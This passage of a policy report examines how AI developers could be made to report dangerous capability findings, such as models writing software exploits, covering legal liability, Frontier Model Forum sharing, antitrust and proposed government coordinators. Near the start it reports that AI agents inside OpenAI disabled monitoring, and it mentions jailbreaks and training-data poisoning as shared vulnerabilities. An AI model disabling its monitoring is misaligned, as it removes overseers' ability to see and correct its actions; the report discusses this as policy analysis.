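OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also complained that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The complaint has some merit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's own announcement that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Since information OpenAI volunteered is now evidence against it, another developer's lawyers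 could reasonably conclude that it's safer to publish less.

The financial penalties are hard to predict because they depend on the number of violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with repayment of money that people lost. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At California's rate, it would take 60,000 violations to reach the $150 million in the bond example, which is possible when a company has millions of customers. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson because the company had sent out so many misleading communications about a medical implant. A promise made once on a web page might produce far fewer violations.

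California can also act on some broken promises directly, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) describes such an accusation. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models. The watchdog could make this accusation because OpenAI had committed to a specific document that anyone could look for.

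### Statements to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose the main risks. Anthropic's registration statement, called an S-1, which it made public in October, has 93 pages of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the 69,800 words of risk factors with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warns that its views on safety could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

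Mowshowitz finds the same filing rather tame, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making AI systems behave as intended like an ordinary business matter. Both readings can be right. The warnings are extreme by the standards of share offerings, but a company could write all of them without running a single test. Investors can learn from them that AI might be catastrophic, but the warnings don't identify which software defenders should patch.

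The filing matters more if a specific result contradicts it. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. If the hypothetical company told investors that its models "could in future" write exploits when its security team already had nine such exploits, investors might have a case. Buyers in a public offering can sue over an important false statement, or over the omission of a fact the filing needed to include, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company also has to keep its filing accurate while the sale is pending, which may be one reason Anthropic amended its filing in November to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

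Securities law is a poor substitute for a report to defenders, though. It concerns facts that affect the value of a company's shares, and a dangerous capability might even raise that value. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for a filing's accuracy, as the cover of Anthropic's amendment states, so it is not checking test results. Any damages go to investors. A company that raises all its money privately never has to file an S-1, although it is still banned from defrauding investors.

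### Negligence

A hospital that suffered an attack could instead sue the AI company for negligence. It would have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused its loss. Duty is the difficult part, because the law doesn't generally require people to warn strangers about dangers somebody else created.

The hospital's case would depend heavily on which tools the attackers used. If they used the company's own model, the hospital could argue that the company had created the danger and knew about it from its tests. If they found the flaw with a rival's model, the hospital would have to argue that the company should have warned it about a defect in another firm's product, which criminals had exploited with the rival's model. A court might well reject that argument, even though a report would have helped the hospital just as much in either case.

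A public promise can strengthen the claim. Under the rule of negligent undertaking, a person who takes on a task that protects others may be liable for doing it carelessly, especially if somebody relied on it. A company that promised to warn a government agency and set up a team to do so might therefore owe more care than one that promised nothing. Courts disagree about whether a promise alone is enough. A private suit against OpenAI and Altman, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes claims for negligent failure to warn and negligent undertaking, so a California court may have to consider how these rules apply to an AI developer. A ruling would still not settle whether a developer has to warn people who don't use its product.

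### Why silence is harder to punish

The law usually treats a false statement as wrong in itself, but punishes silence only if a company had a duty to speak. The FTC made this distinction in a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver. The company had known about the danger for years and failed to warn its customers adequately. The FTC decided that the company's silence was not deceptive, because it did not make anything the company had said misleading. It found the silence unfair instead, which required proof of substantial harm that customers could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighed. This would be difficult to prove for a capability finding that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

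The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main rule against fraud in share trading. They can sue only if leaving out a fact made a statement misleading. The rules for public offerings are stricter about omissions, but they apply only to what a filing has to contain.

Silence also leaves less evidence than public statements do. Anyone can save a company's safety promises and compare them with later events, but to prove that the company withheld a finding, an investigator first has to learn that a test took place.

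These rules give developers a reason to keep their promises vague. If a developer publishes "we will notify the government within 72 hours" and then doesn't, the FTC, its investors and perhaps a hospital would have grounds to sue. They would have much weaker grounds against a developer that published nothing, or said only that it "may" notify somebody, even if that developer was hiding a more dangerous model. Stricter enforcement could therefore lead developers to make fewer promises.

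Buyers, insurers and regulators can partly correct this by asking every developer directly, every quarter, whether any of its models, released or not, has written a working exploit for an unknown flaw. A developer that answers "no" when one has is making a false statement, which is much easier to punish under the law than silence. The developer could still refuse to answer, but the buyer would know that it had refused and could buy from another developer.

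## Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six large AI developers that make up the Frontier Model Forum, have agreed on a way to share capability findings with one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, describes the arrangement as voluntary. As far as the public knows, members are allowed but not required to share a finding.

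### How a finding travels between members

If the hypothetical company belonged to the Forum, it could tell the other members about its nine exploits. The outside evaluator who confirmed them could not, because the agreement covers only member firms. Members can share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in frontier AI models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats to those models, such as details of people trying to break into them;
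- "capabilities of concern", the Forum's term for dangerous capabilities.

The company's capability finding belongs in the third category, which is broader than Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's promises to notify governments because it doesn't depend on a release, an incident or a safety level. The nine flaws fit less well, because the first category is for flaws in AI models and these are in other people's software. The company could include an exploit as evidence of what its model can do, but the Forum did not design the channel to get flaws fixed.

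The information goes to the other members, particularly their teams that build protections against these risks. Some members also make operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so it reaches a few important defenders. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the information.

| Permitted use | What a member might do with news of the nine exploits |
|---|---|
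| Threat detection and security | Watch for attacks that resemble the exploits |
| Safe development of models | Train its own model to refuse similar requests |
| Incident response | Plan for an attack of this kind |
| Model evaluations | Test whether its own model can do the same |
| Safeguards | Block known tricks for getting exploits out of a model |
| Safety research | Study how the ability develops and how to measure it |
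| Safety guidance | Revise its internal rules on dangerous models |
| Monitoring and detection | Look for customers who are using its model to find flaws |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix the same flaws in its own systems |

The fourth use may be the most valuable, because a rival with a similar model might not know that its model has the same ability. But the list doesn't include warning anyone else. A member that used the file-transfer tool could protect its own copy, but it would have no permission to alert a hospital, a government or the tool's maker unless the full agreement allows more than the summary describes.

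The Forum says it has built legal and technical protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but it doesn't explain how they work. Outsiders don't know whether a report carries the sender's name, who at each company may read it, or what happens to a member that uses it to improve a product. Limits on use are also hard to enforce, because a researcher who learns which kind of training made a rival's model good at hacking can't forget it. The sender can reduce that risk by describing the test result but not the training, much as Kolt and colleagues recommend.

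### What the members have shared

The Forum had arranged some exchanges before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other companies. Those findings were about to become public, so the companies gave up little by sharing them.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which is a finding about what a model can do. The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", so members may well have shared some. The update gives no figures for any category, so it is unclear how much of the exchange concerns capability findings.

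Jailbreaks probably make up most of what members share, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If each of the six members contributes one, each receives five in return. A company whose model is the first to write exploits for unknown flaws has less reason to share that finding, since the other members have nothing equivalent to offer and would learn that they are behind. In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories withhold more findings for this reason.

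The clearest reported use of the channel since then also served the members' commercial interests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers. Detecting this copying has a safety benefit, because the copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, but a company would want to stop it even if its model were harmless.

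#### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, the number of reports or how long members take to send them. It says that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but doesn't identify any that an outsider could verify. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether Anthropic told the other members what Claude Mythos Preview could do before telling the public, or whether a member has received five companies' findings and never sent any of its own.

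Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that the abilities of models like Mythos should not have come as a surprise (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He cited researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%.

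The forecast is decent evidence that officials could have seen the general trend in public data. They could not have learned from it when a particular model would start writing working exploits, which is the kind of information the Forum's channel is meant for. The channel had been open for more than a year when Meserole testified, and he still thought policymakers knew too little about the trend.

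The Forum could publish a yearly count of reports in each category, along with the typical delay between a test and its report. Because the Forum has only six members, a monthly count might reveal which one had found something, but a yearly total would reveal very little.

### Who is outside the agreement

Meserole named the same six members in June 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no announcement of a new member by 10 September. SpaceX is carrying out the White House accord but is not a member. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are not members either.

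In February the Forum intended to extend the exchange through a pilot with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and exploring what it might share with governments. By September it had not announced that either the pilot or any sharing with governments had begun. Individual members do brief governments, and several have testing agreements with the American centre, but those channels are separate from the Forum, so a report to the Forum doesn't automatically reach an official.

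The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements for developers that want to join. They must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and commit to participating and contributing money for at least three years. The safety requirement keeps dangerous details away from companies that might mishandle them, but it also keeps warnings from careless developers, which may be the least likely to discover dangers in their own models.

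### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can violate it by exchanging information if the exchange helps them stop competing. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* gives the example of Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and sent it back to them. The Justice Department alleged that the data helped the producers raise prices and cut output.

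Sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to help anyone do that, but sharing a capability finding might. Suppose the hypothetical company tells its rivals that its unreleased model can write exploits and that it will delay the launch by three months to build safeguards. Each rival learns how advanced the model is and that it can take longer over its own without falling behind. Customers might then wait longer for better products, and a court might infer that the companies had agreed to slow down. The company could lower this risk by leaving out launch dates, prices and customers, but without the launch date, other members would know less about how soon to expect attackers with the same ability.

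Courts usually weigh how much such an exchange harms competition against how much it helps competition. Safety is hard to use as a defense because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. Forum members would do better to argue that sharing test results doesn't restrict competition at all.

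The Justice Department and the FTC used to offer some help with this question in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, according to the law-firm alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026, the agencies began asking the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed information sharing as one possible subject. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the agencies have in the past considered well-structured exchanges of technical cyber threat information unlikely to raise concerns. That is more reassuring for the nine flaws than for a report on how capable an unreleased model is.

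#### The dispute over a slowdown

The request for clarity became harder to separate from a more controversial one in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration dismissed the idea as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A private lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

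Although none of this was about sharing test results, a company's lawyers will know that plaintiffs in such an antitrust case could demand its messages to rivals and, if they won, recover three times their losses. A short warning about a dangerous model could look like collusion if a delay followed, even if the company had decided on the delay alone.

Many antitrust specialists think existing law is adequate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work under existing law than the debate over an exemption suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of experts about the harder case of coordinated slowdowns for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge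 the company's plan.

Such a letter would suit the Forum because it would let the Forum describe exactly what members may say about an unreleased model, though it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. In 2014, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform for sharing cyber threat information. Meserole has asked for guidance on antitrust and on export controls, which can restrict sharing technical details with foreign nationals.

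### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust liability when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It also exempts this information from public-records requests when a company sends it to the federal government. To be protected, companies must meet conditions such as removing unrelated personal data. The protection doesn't cover exchanges of prices or competitive plans.

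The Act's definitions cover some parts of the hypothetical company's news better than others.

| What the company shares | Covered by the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in the file-transfer tool, with the exploit | Yes | The definition includes security vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them |
| A jailbreak that makes the model write exploits | Arguable | It defeats a safeguard, but perhaps not one that protects a computer system or its data |
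| The finding that the model can exploit unknown flaws | Doubtful | It describes an ability, and nobody has attacked anything |
| Evidence that a model can help make a pathogen | No | The Act concerns only cybersecurity |

The company's best argument on the third row is that an indicator can be "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but the Act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to unauthorised harm. The model's abilities would be an attribute of an attack if criminals were already using it, but there is no such action to describe while only the security team has used it, on the company's own machines. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the company to send the nine exploits but delete the capability finding, which is the sentence explaining that the model can produce more.

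Even where the Act applies, it only makes reporting safer for a company that already wants to report. It does not require anyone to share information, or require recipients to warn anybody.

The protection could also lapse. Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions, the latest of which runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want to use the annual defence bill to renew it for ten years (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, and the Senate is deadlocked (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A House bill introduced on 8 December would extend the Act only to 19 March.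 The Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026), so a company can't assume that a report it sends next spring will have the same protection as one it sends today.

### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

The Forum fears that reporting duties would discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Suppose a law gave developers 72 hours to notify a regulator after sharing a dangerous finding with a rival. Engineers who found something dangerous might want to warn the other members the same afternoon, while they were still checking the result. Their company's lawyers would tell them to wait, because the message would start the 72-hour period and prove what the company knew. The Forum also warns that short deadlines based on the assumption that a company has finished its analysis produce unreliable reports.

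This is a strong argument against making sharing trigger a duty to report, but a much weaker one against a duty to report the finding itself. If the 72 hours ran from the test result, the company would have to report to the regulator even if it told its rivals nothing.

Its lawyers might still worry about creating evidence. The 2015 Act partly addresses this by generally barring officials from regulating or punishing companies' lawful activities on the basis of information those companies share with the government under the Act. A law on capability findings could similarly protect messages between developers while still penalising a company that never reported the result.

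The Forum's design gives outsiders a reason to want such a law. Its members fund it and oversee it through a board of their own representatives, according to its *Our mission* page. The people best placed to notice that a member has withheld a finding therefore work for that member or its competitors, and all of these companies may want the freedom to do the same later. The Forum has announced no penalty for withholding a finding. The other members could stop sharing with a company that never contributes, but that would do little to deter a company so far ahead that it had little to learn from them.

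Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" when discussing the White House accord, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The Forum has published too little to show whether her verdict also applies to it. Its members' information sharing may have prevented serious harm that they can't safely describe. But a hospital outside the Forum has no way to know whether six companies have already discussed a danger to its systems, and none of the six has promised to tell it.

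## A central coordinator for capability reports

The arrangements described so far mostly leave the finder to work out who needs to hear about a dangerous capability, which is easy to get wrong. An AI company may not know which firms make the software that hospitals depend on, and an academic biologist may have no contacts in government. Since 1988, software security has had organisations that do this job for the finder, and researchers have proposed similar ones for AI capabilities.

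### How reports of software flaws travel

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to write a fix, and then publishes the details. A coordinator helps when the finder can't reach the maker or when one flaw affects many companies' products. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research organisation that the US government funds.

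Suppose the flaw in the file-transfer tool is in a piece of free code that two hundred other products also contain. The AI company could report it through CERT/CC's platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC would check the report, contact as many of the products' makers as it could identify, and help them prepare their fixes together, so that the first maker to publish a fix didn't expose the other products. Its standard policy is to publish the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not every maker is ready.

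That deadline creates much of the pressure on makers to fix flaws. CERT/CC can't order a fix, but a maker that does nothing knows that customers and attackers will both hear about the flaw in about six weeks.

#### Why capabilities are harder to coordinate

A dangerous capability may have no patch. A model that refuses to use the ability still has it, and another company may soon train a model that has it too. CERT/CC can try to list the products that contain a piece of faulty code, but a full list of the models that can write exploits would require testing every model and would be out of date within months.

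The people at risk may also work outside the software industry. If a model can design a dangerous virus, those who could help defend against it include vaccine researchers and the companies that make DNA to order, few of whom read software security notices.

The threat of publication makes software companies cooperate with CERT/CC, but it would be much less useful to a coordinator for AI capability reports. Publication would embarrass the AI developer, but defenders, rather than the developer, need most of the time before publication. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) argue that defenders can get ahead of attackers only while attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. Publishing would tell attackers that the capability exists. A capability coordinator would therefore have to stay quiet for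 as long as it could, and so give up the threat of publication.

### The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues

O'Brien and five co-authors designed their reporting system after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, research and civil society. They use "dual-use capabilities" to mean dangerous capabilities, some of which defenders can also use. Developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers and government testers could send reports to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important ones to defenders, including government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and DNA-synthesis companies.

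#### What a report contains

A report would name the developer and the model, and the evaluator if an outsider ran the tests. It would state how sensitive the information is and describe the developer's safeguards and plans for responding. It would also state how much computing power was used in training, the type of chips and their location.

The most demanding item is a full account of the dangerous-capability tests run on the model during training and before release, with their results. This would include reassuring results as well as alarming ones, so it would expose skipped tests, much as a public record of tests would. But a company that wanted to report only its nine exploits would also have to send its biology results, which might discourage it from reporting voluntarily.

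O'Brien and colleagues would leave the model's design, training data and training techniques out of the report. Kolt and colleagues would let governments, but not competitors, see how a developer built its model. The narrower report gives spies less to steal, but it also makes it harder for officials to judge how soon another company could produce a similar model.

#### Triage and response

The coordinator would sort reports by urgency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adapting a system that Carnegie Mellon developed for software flaws and that CISA now uses. Its users answer questions such as how easily attackers could automate an attack and how badly the public would suffer, and the answers lead to one of four recommended responses, from "Track" to "Act". The categories would need agreed numbers, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

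Each report would then go to a working group for its type of risk. CISA would tentatively lead the group on cyberattacks, and the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the one on biological weapons. No agency is an obvious choice to handle reports of models that act outside human control, so the coordinator would handle those itself. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

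The office would have 15 staff, cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. The estimated number of reports assumes that most come from five to ten leading companies, each testing about once a quarter. Ten companies reporting quarterly on six types of risk would send 240 reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each staff member would handle about 67 a year, or more than one a week. That would leave enough time to read each report and call the developer, but not to repeat the tests, so under the proposal Congress would also pay for government testers.

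#### Four gaps

O'Brien and colleagues based this design on four gaps they found in 2024. Developments since then have narrowed some of them and widened others.

| Gap | The problem in 2024 | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous | Government testers have more experience, but companies still set their own thresholds |
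| Reporting | Finders feared leaks and penalties, and had no clear place to send a voluntary report | California protects some employees who report, but only for a narrow set of dangers |
| Coordination | The Commerce Department's export-control office received mandatory reports but was poorly placed to share them | The duty to send those reports ended in January 2025 |
| Defence | No agency clearly owned risks such as deception or loss of control | Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies new work on cyber risks, but not on these |

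The law can make some capabilities risky to test or report. If a model works out secret information about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it could face criminal penalties for receiving or mishandling the answer. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug might require a chemist to make the drug. A coordinator could tell finders in advance how to handle such results, but only a change in the law could fully protect them.

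### Two scenarios from report to response

O'Brien and colleagues work through one cyber scenario and one biological scenario. The first is close to the case of the nine exploits.

#### A model that attacks infrastructure

A developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without help. It reports this to the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its use.

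Agencies responsible for energy, water and other sectors then work with the developer, using the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. Policymakers also require American AI developers to protect their models better against theft. A year later, a hostile country develops a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect because the major flaws are gone.

The story depends on the operators installing the fixes within that year. Experience in 2026 suggests that this is the hard part. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by early September, Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings from Project Glasswing, of which only 202 had been fixed. Slow reporting explains part of the low figure, since about 90% of the findings had not yet reached Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. But after five months, only about 7% of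 the 2,736 findings in the ledger had been fixed. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, though his figures come from Anthropic's own records.

#### A tool that designs viruses

In the second scenario, a specialised AI tool for biology can design viruses after further training on pathogen data. With each new version, more of the designs would probably work. Academic researchers discover the danger while testing the latest version before its release. Models of AI progress suggest that many more groups could build something similar within six to twelve months, and one of them might let anyone download theirs.

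If the law required the developer to report, the researchers would tell the developer and the developer would tell the coordinator. Otherwise, if the developer stayed silent, the researchers could go to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel. The coordinator would send the report to the biological working group, whose lead would have a military laboratory test the finding experimentally. Other health and security agencies would assess which pathogens the tool could produce.

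No patch can deal with this danger, so the response consists of several partial measures:

- The agencies may ask the developer to limit the tool to people with a recognised institution and a good reason to use it.
- DNA-synthesis companies work with researchers on better screening. Current methods mostly compare an order with known dangerous sequences, and the tool can design a dangerous protein that doesn't resemble any of them.
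- The government could push for each design to carry a signed digital certificate showing what the user asked for, which a DNA company could check before filling the order.
- Government scientists could use the tool to design vaccines.

The cyber scenario needs cooperation mainly from one developer and from operators who benefit directly from the fixes. The biological scenario also needs DNA companies to pay for new screening that mostly protects other people, and a company that refuses might win customers from those that agree. A security team can safely try an exploit on its own machines, but a virus design may be dangerous to test at all.

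The reporting step is also weaker in practice, because California's whistleblower protections would not cover academic testers and the tool may be too small for the state laws on frontier models to apply.

### What could start without Congress

Developers could carry out several of the recommendations now. They could give independent researchers a clear way to report dangerous capabilities, publish how quickly they respond, and plan what to do about each kind of finding. They could also rehearse those plans with the agencies they would call. A standards body or the Frontier Model Forum could write a common report form, and a president could assign lead agencies to the working groups by executive order.

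O'Brien and colleagues propose contracts between finders and government agencies, adapted from the information-sharing agreements that the Department of Homeland Security already uses with outside organisations. The finder would promise accurate and complete information, and the agencies would promise to keep it secure, use it only for agreed purposes and not pass it to competitors. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of the proposal by members of the same team, suggests that the agreement could also rule out using the information in antitrust cases.

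The breach procedures in these agreements would apply to an agency that leaked or misused a report, but O'Brien and colleagues describe no equivalent for a finder that withheld one. Omitting one makes sense as a way to attract companies, but it leaves the enforcement gap open.

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to submit capability reports by a set deadline. They cite as a precedent a 2022 law that sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents. They also want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, protection for whistleblowers and a budget for the coordinator. A president could find some money for a small office without Congress, but couldn't guarantee that the next president would keep it.

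### Who should run it

O'Brien and colleagues want a coordinator with technical expertise, good relationships with finders and defenders, independence and very strong security. No existing organisation has all of these. The shorter proposal gave the role to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, mainly because it already received test results under President Biden's order, which is no longer in force. The government also used export controls in June 2026 to take Anthropic's models off the market, so a company might hesitate to report dangerous capabilities to the office that administers those controls.

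Four other kinds of host are available.

| | Security agency (CISA) | Standards body (NIST's AI testing centre) | University centre (CERT/CC) | Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Has worked with infrastructure operators for years, but has lost staff and partnerships | Not a regulator, but increasingly close to the White House | Decades of trust among researchers and software makers | Probably good among its six members |
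| Secrecy | Can handle classified reports | Can test models in classified settings | Used to keeping flaws private until publication | Reports go to competitors |
| Expertise | Cyberattacks and infrastructure | Testing AI models | Software flaws | The models themselves |
| Conflicts of interest | Political pressure | Political pressure, and a need for companies' goodwill | Depends on government money | The companies that should report also fund and govern it |
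| Power to act | Can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws | Little | Can publish | No announced penalties |

The Forum is the weakest choice for a central register because non-members would have to send their secrets to an organisation that their largest competitors control. The Forum would be more useful for writing the common report form, where its members' knowledge matters more than their independence.

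CISA has the most power, but mainly over computer systems, so it could do little about a tool for designing biological viruses. The standards body looks best in principle because it already tests models for several kinds of danger and can't punish the companies that talk to it. This lack of enforcement power matters less in this design because other agencies would lead the response. But adding an $8 million coordinator would nearly double the body's budget, and its closeness to the White House may make companies and the public doubt that it will judge reports on their merits.

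A university centre such as CERT/CC is the most practical fallback. O'Brien and colleagues say that a non-governmental coordinator might not need legislation or an executive order and could probably hire faster. They still prefer a government office because the reports would bear on national security. CERT/CC would need biologists, more secure facilities and some way to hand over a report that was too dangerous to publish.

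### Two proposals for flaws and one for secrets

Other researchers have borrowed from software security to deal with AI flaws more generally. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 experts for a Disclosure Coordination Center. It finds that many researchers don't report flaws at all, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The centre would send a standard report to everyone affected. The proposal also includes rewards for finding flaws and legal wording to protect good-faith researchers.

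If a researcher discovered a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models, one report to this centre could reach all five. Each company could block the jailbreak, but somebody would still have to warn the hospitals about the capability it exposed. The centre would also receive reports of bad mental-health advice and fake intimate images. Those harms deserve attention, but O'Brien and colleagues worry that a body covering every AI risk would get too many reports to spot an extreme danger quickly.

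The protections matter because independent finders take a legal risk. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None of the bills included a safe harbour for researchers who use AI to look for flaws.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, proposes a related process. A developer would first publish what its model is for and how it should behave. A finder could then show that the model behaves differently, and an independent panel would settle any dispute. Such a panel would be a useful addition to the plan by O'Brien and colleagues, who found no clear way to resolve disagreements between an evaluator and a company about how serious a finding is. But the process as a whole doesn't suit the nine exploits,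 because the model was behaving as intended when it found flaws at the security team's request.

#### The AI threat fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a more secretive body, an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information. Companies would supply capability findings, dangerous prompts and signs of suspicious users, and the government would tell them what real attackers are trying to do. Rebecca Hersman is a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI and once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

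This two-way exchange is the main difference from the plan by O'Brien and colleagues. An AI company can test whether its model gives correct advice about growing a pathogen, but it may not know at which step past groups have failed. If intelligence agencies know and tell the company, it can test whether the model helps with that step and block that help. Hersman would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because channels for sharing information about cyberattacks are more developed.

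She calls the dispute between the government and Anthropic over the withdrawal of Mythos 5 in June a "pickup game", in which both sides invented the rules as they went along. A permanent centre might have given both sides the same facts sooner, but they might still have disagreed.

To win companies' trust, Hersman would forbid using shared threat data for regulatory punishment or law enforcement, and would let companies help govern the centre. She also sees a serious legal obstacle in export-control and nonproliferation laws, which restrict sharing information that could help someone make a weapon. A laboratory that passes on a dangerous finding could face civil or criminal penalties, so keeping quiet may be legally safer.

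The centre's secrecy would limit its usefulness. Hersman expects only a few people, all US citizens, to have the necessary security clearance. Others would receive versions with the most sensitive details removed. That could work for a DNA company that only needs to know what to screen for, but it would work less well for a foreign laboratory or an AI company whose best expert on the problem isn't American.

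### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The United States now has a central coordinator for one result of AI capabilities, the large number of software flaws that models find. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the order that set up voluntary testing of models before release, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the help of the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House announced the clearinghouse in July 2026 as Gold Eagle.

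The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage the Gold Eagle initiative, according to the law-firm alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Participation is voluntary. The announcement mentioned open-source and infrastructure partners without naming them, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to take part.

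Reports arrive through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, where anyone can submit one, anonymously if they wish (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*). Software then checks, deduplicates and ranks the reports, and CERT/CC can contact the makers of the affected products. The clearinghouse is also meant to keep organisations from duplicating each other's code scans and to help distribute fixes.

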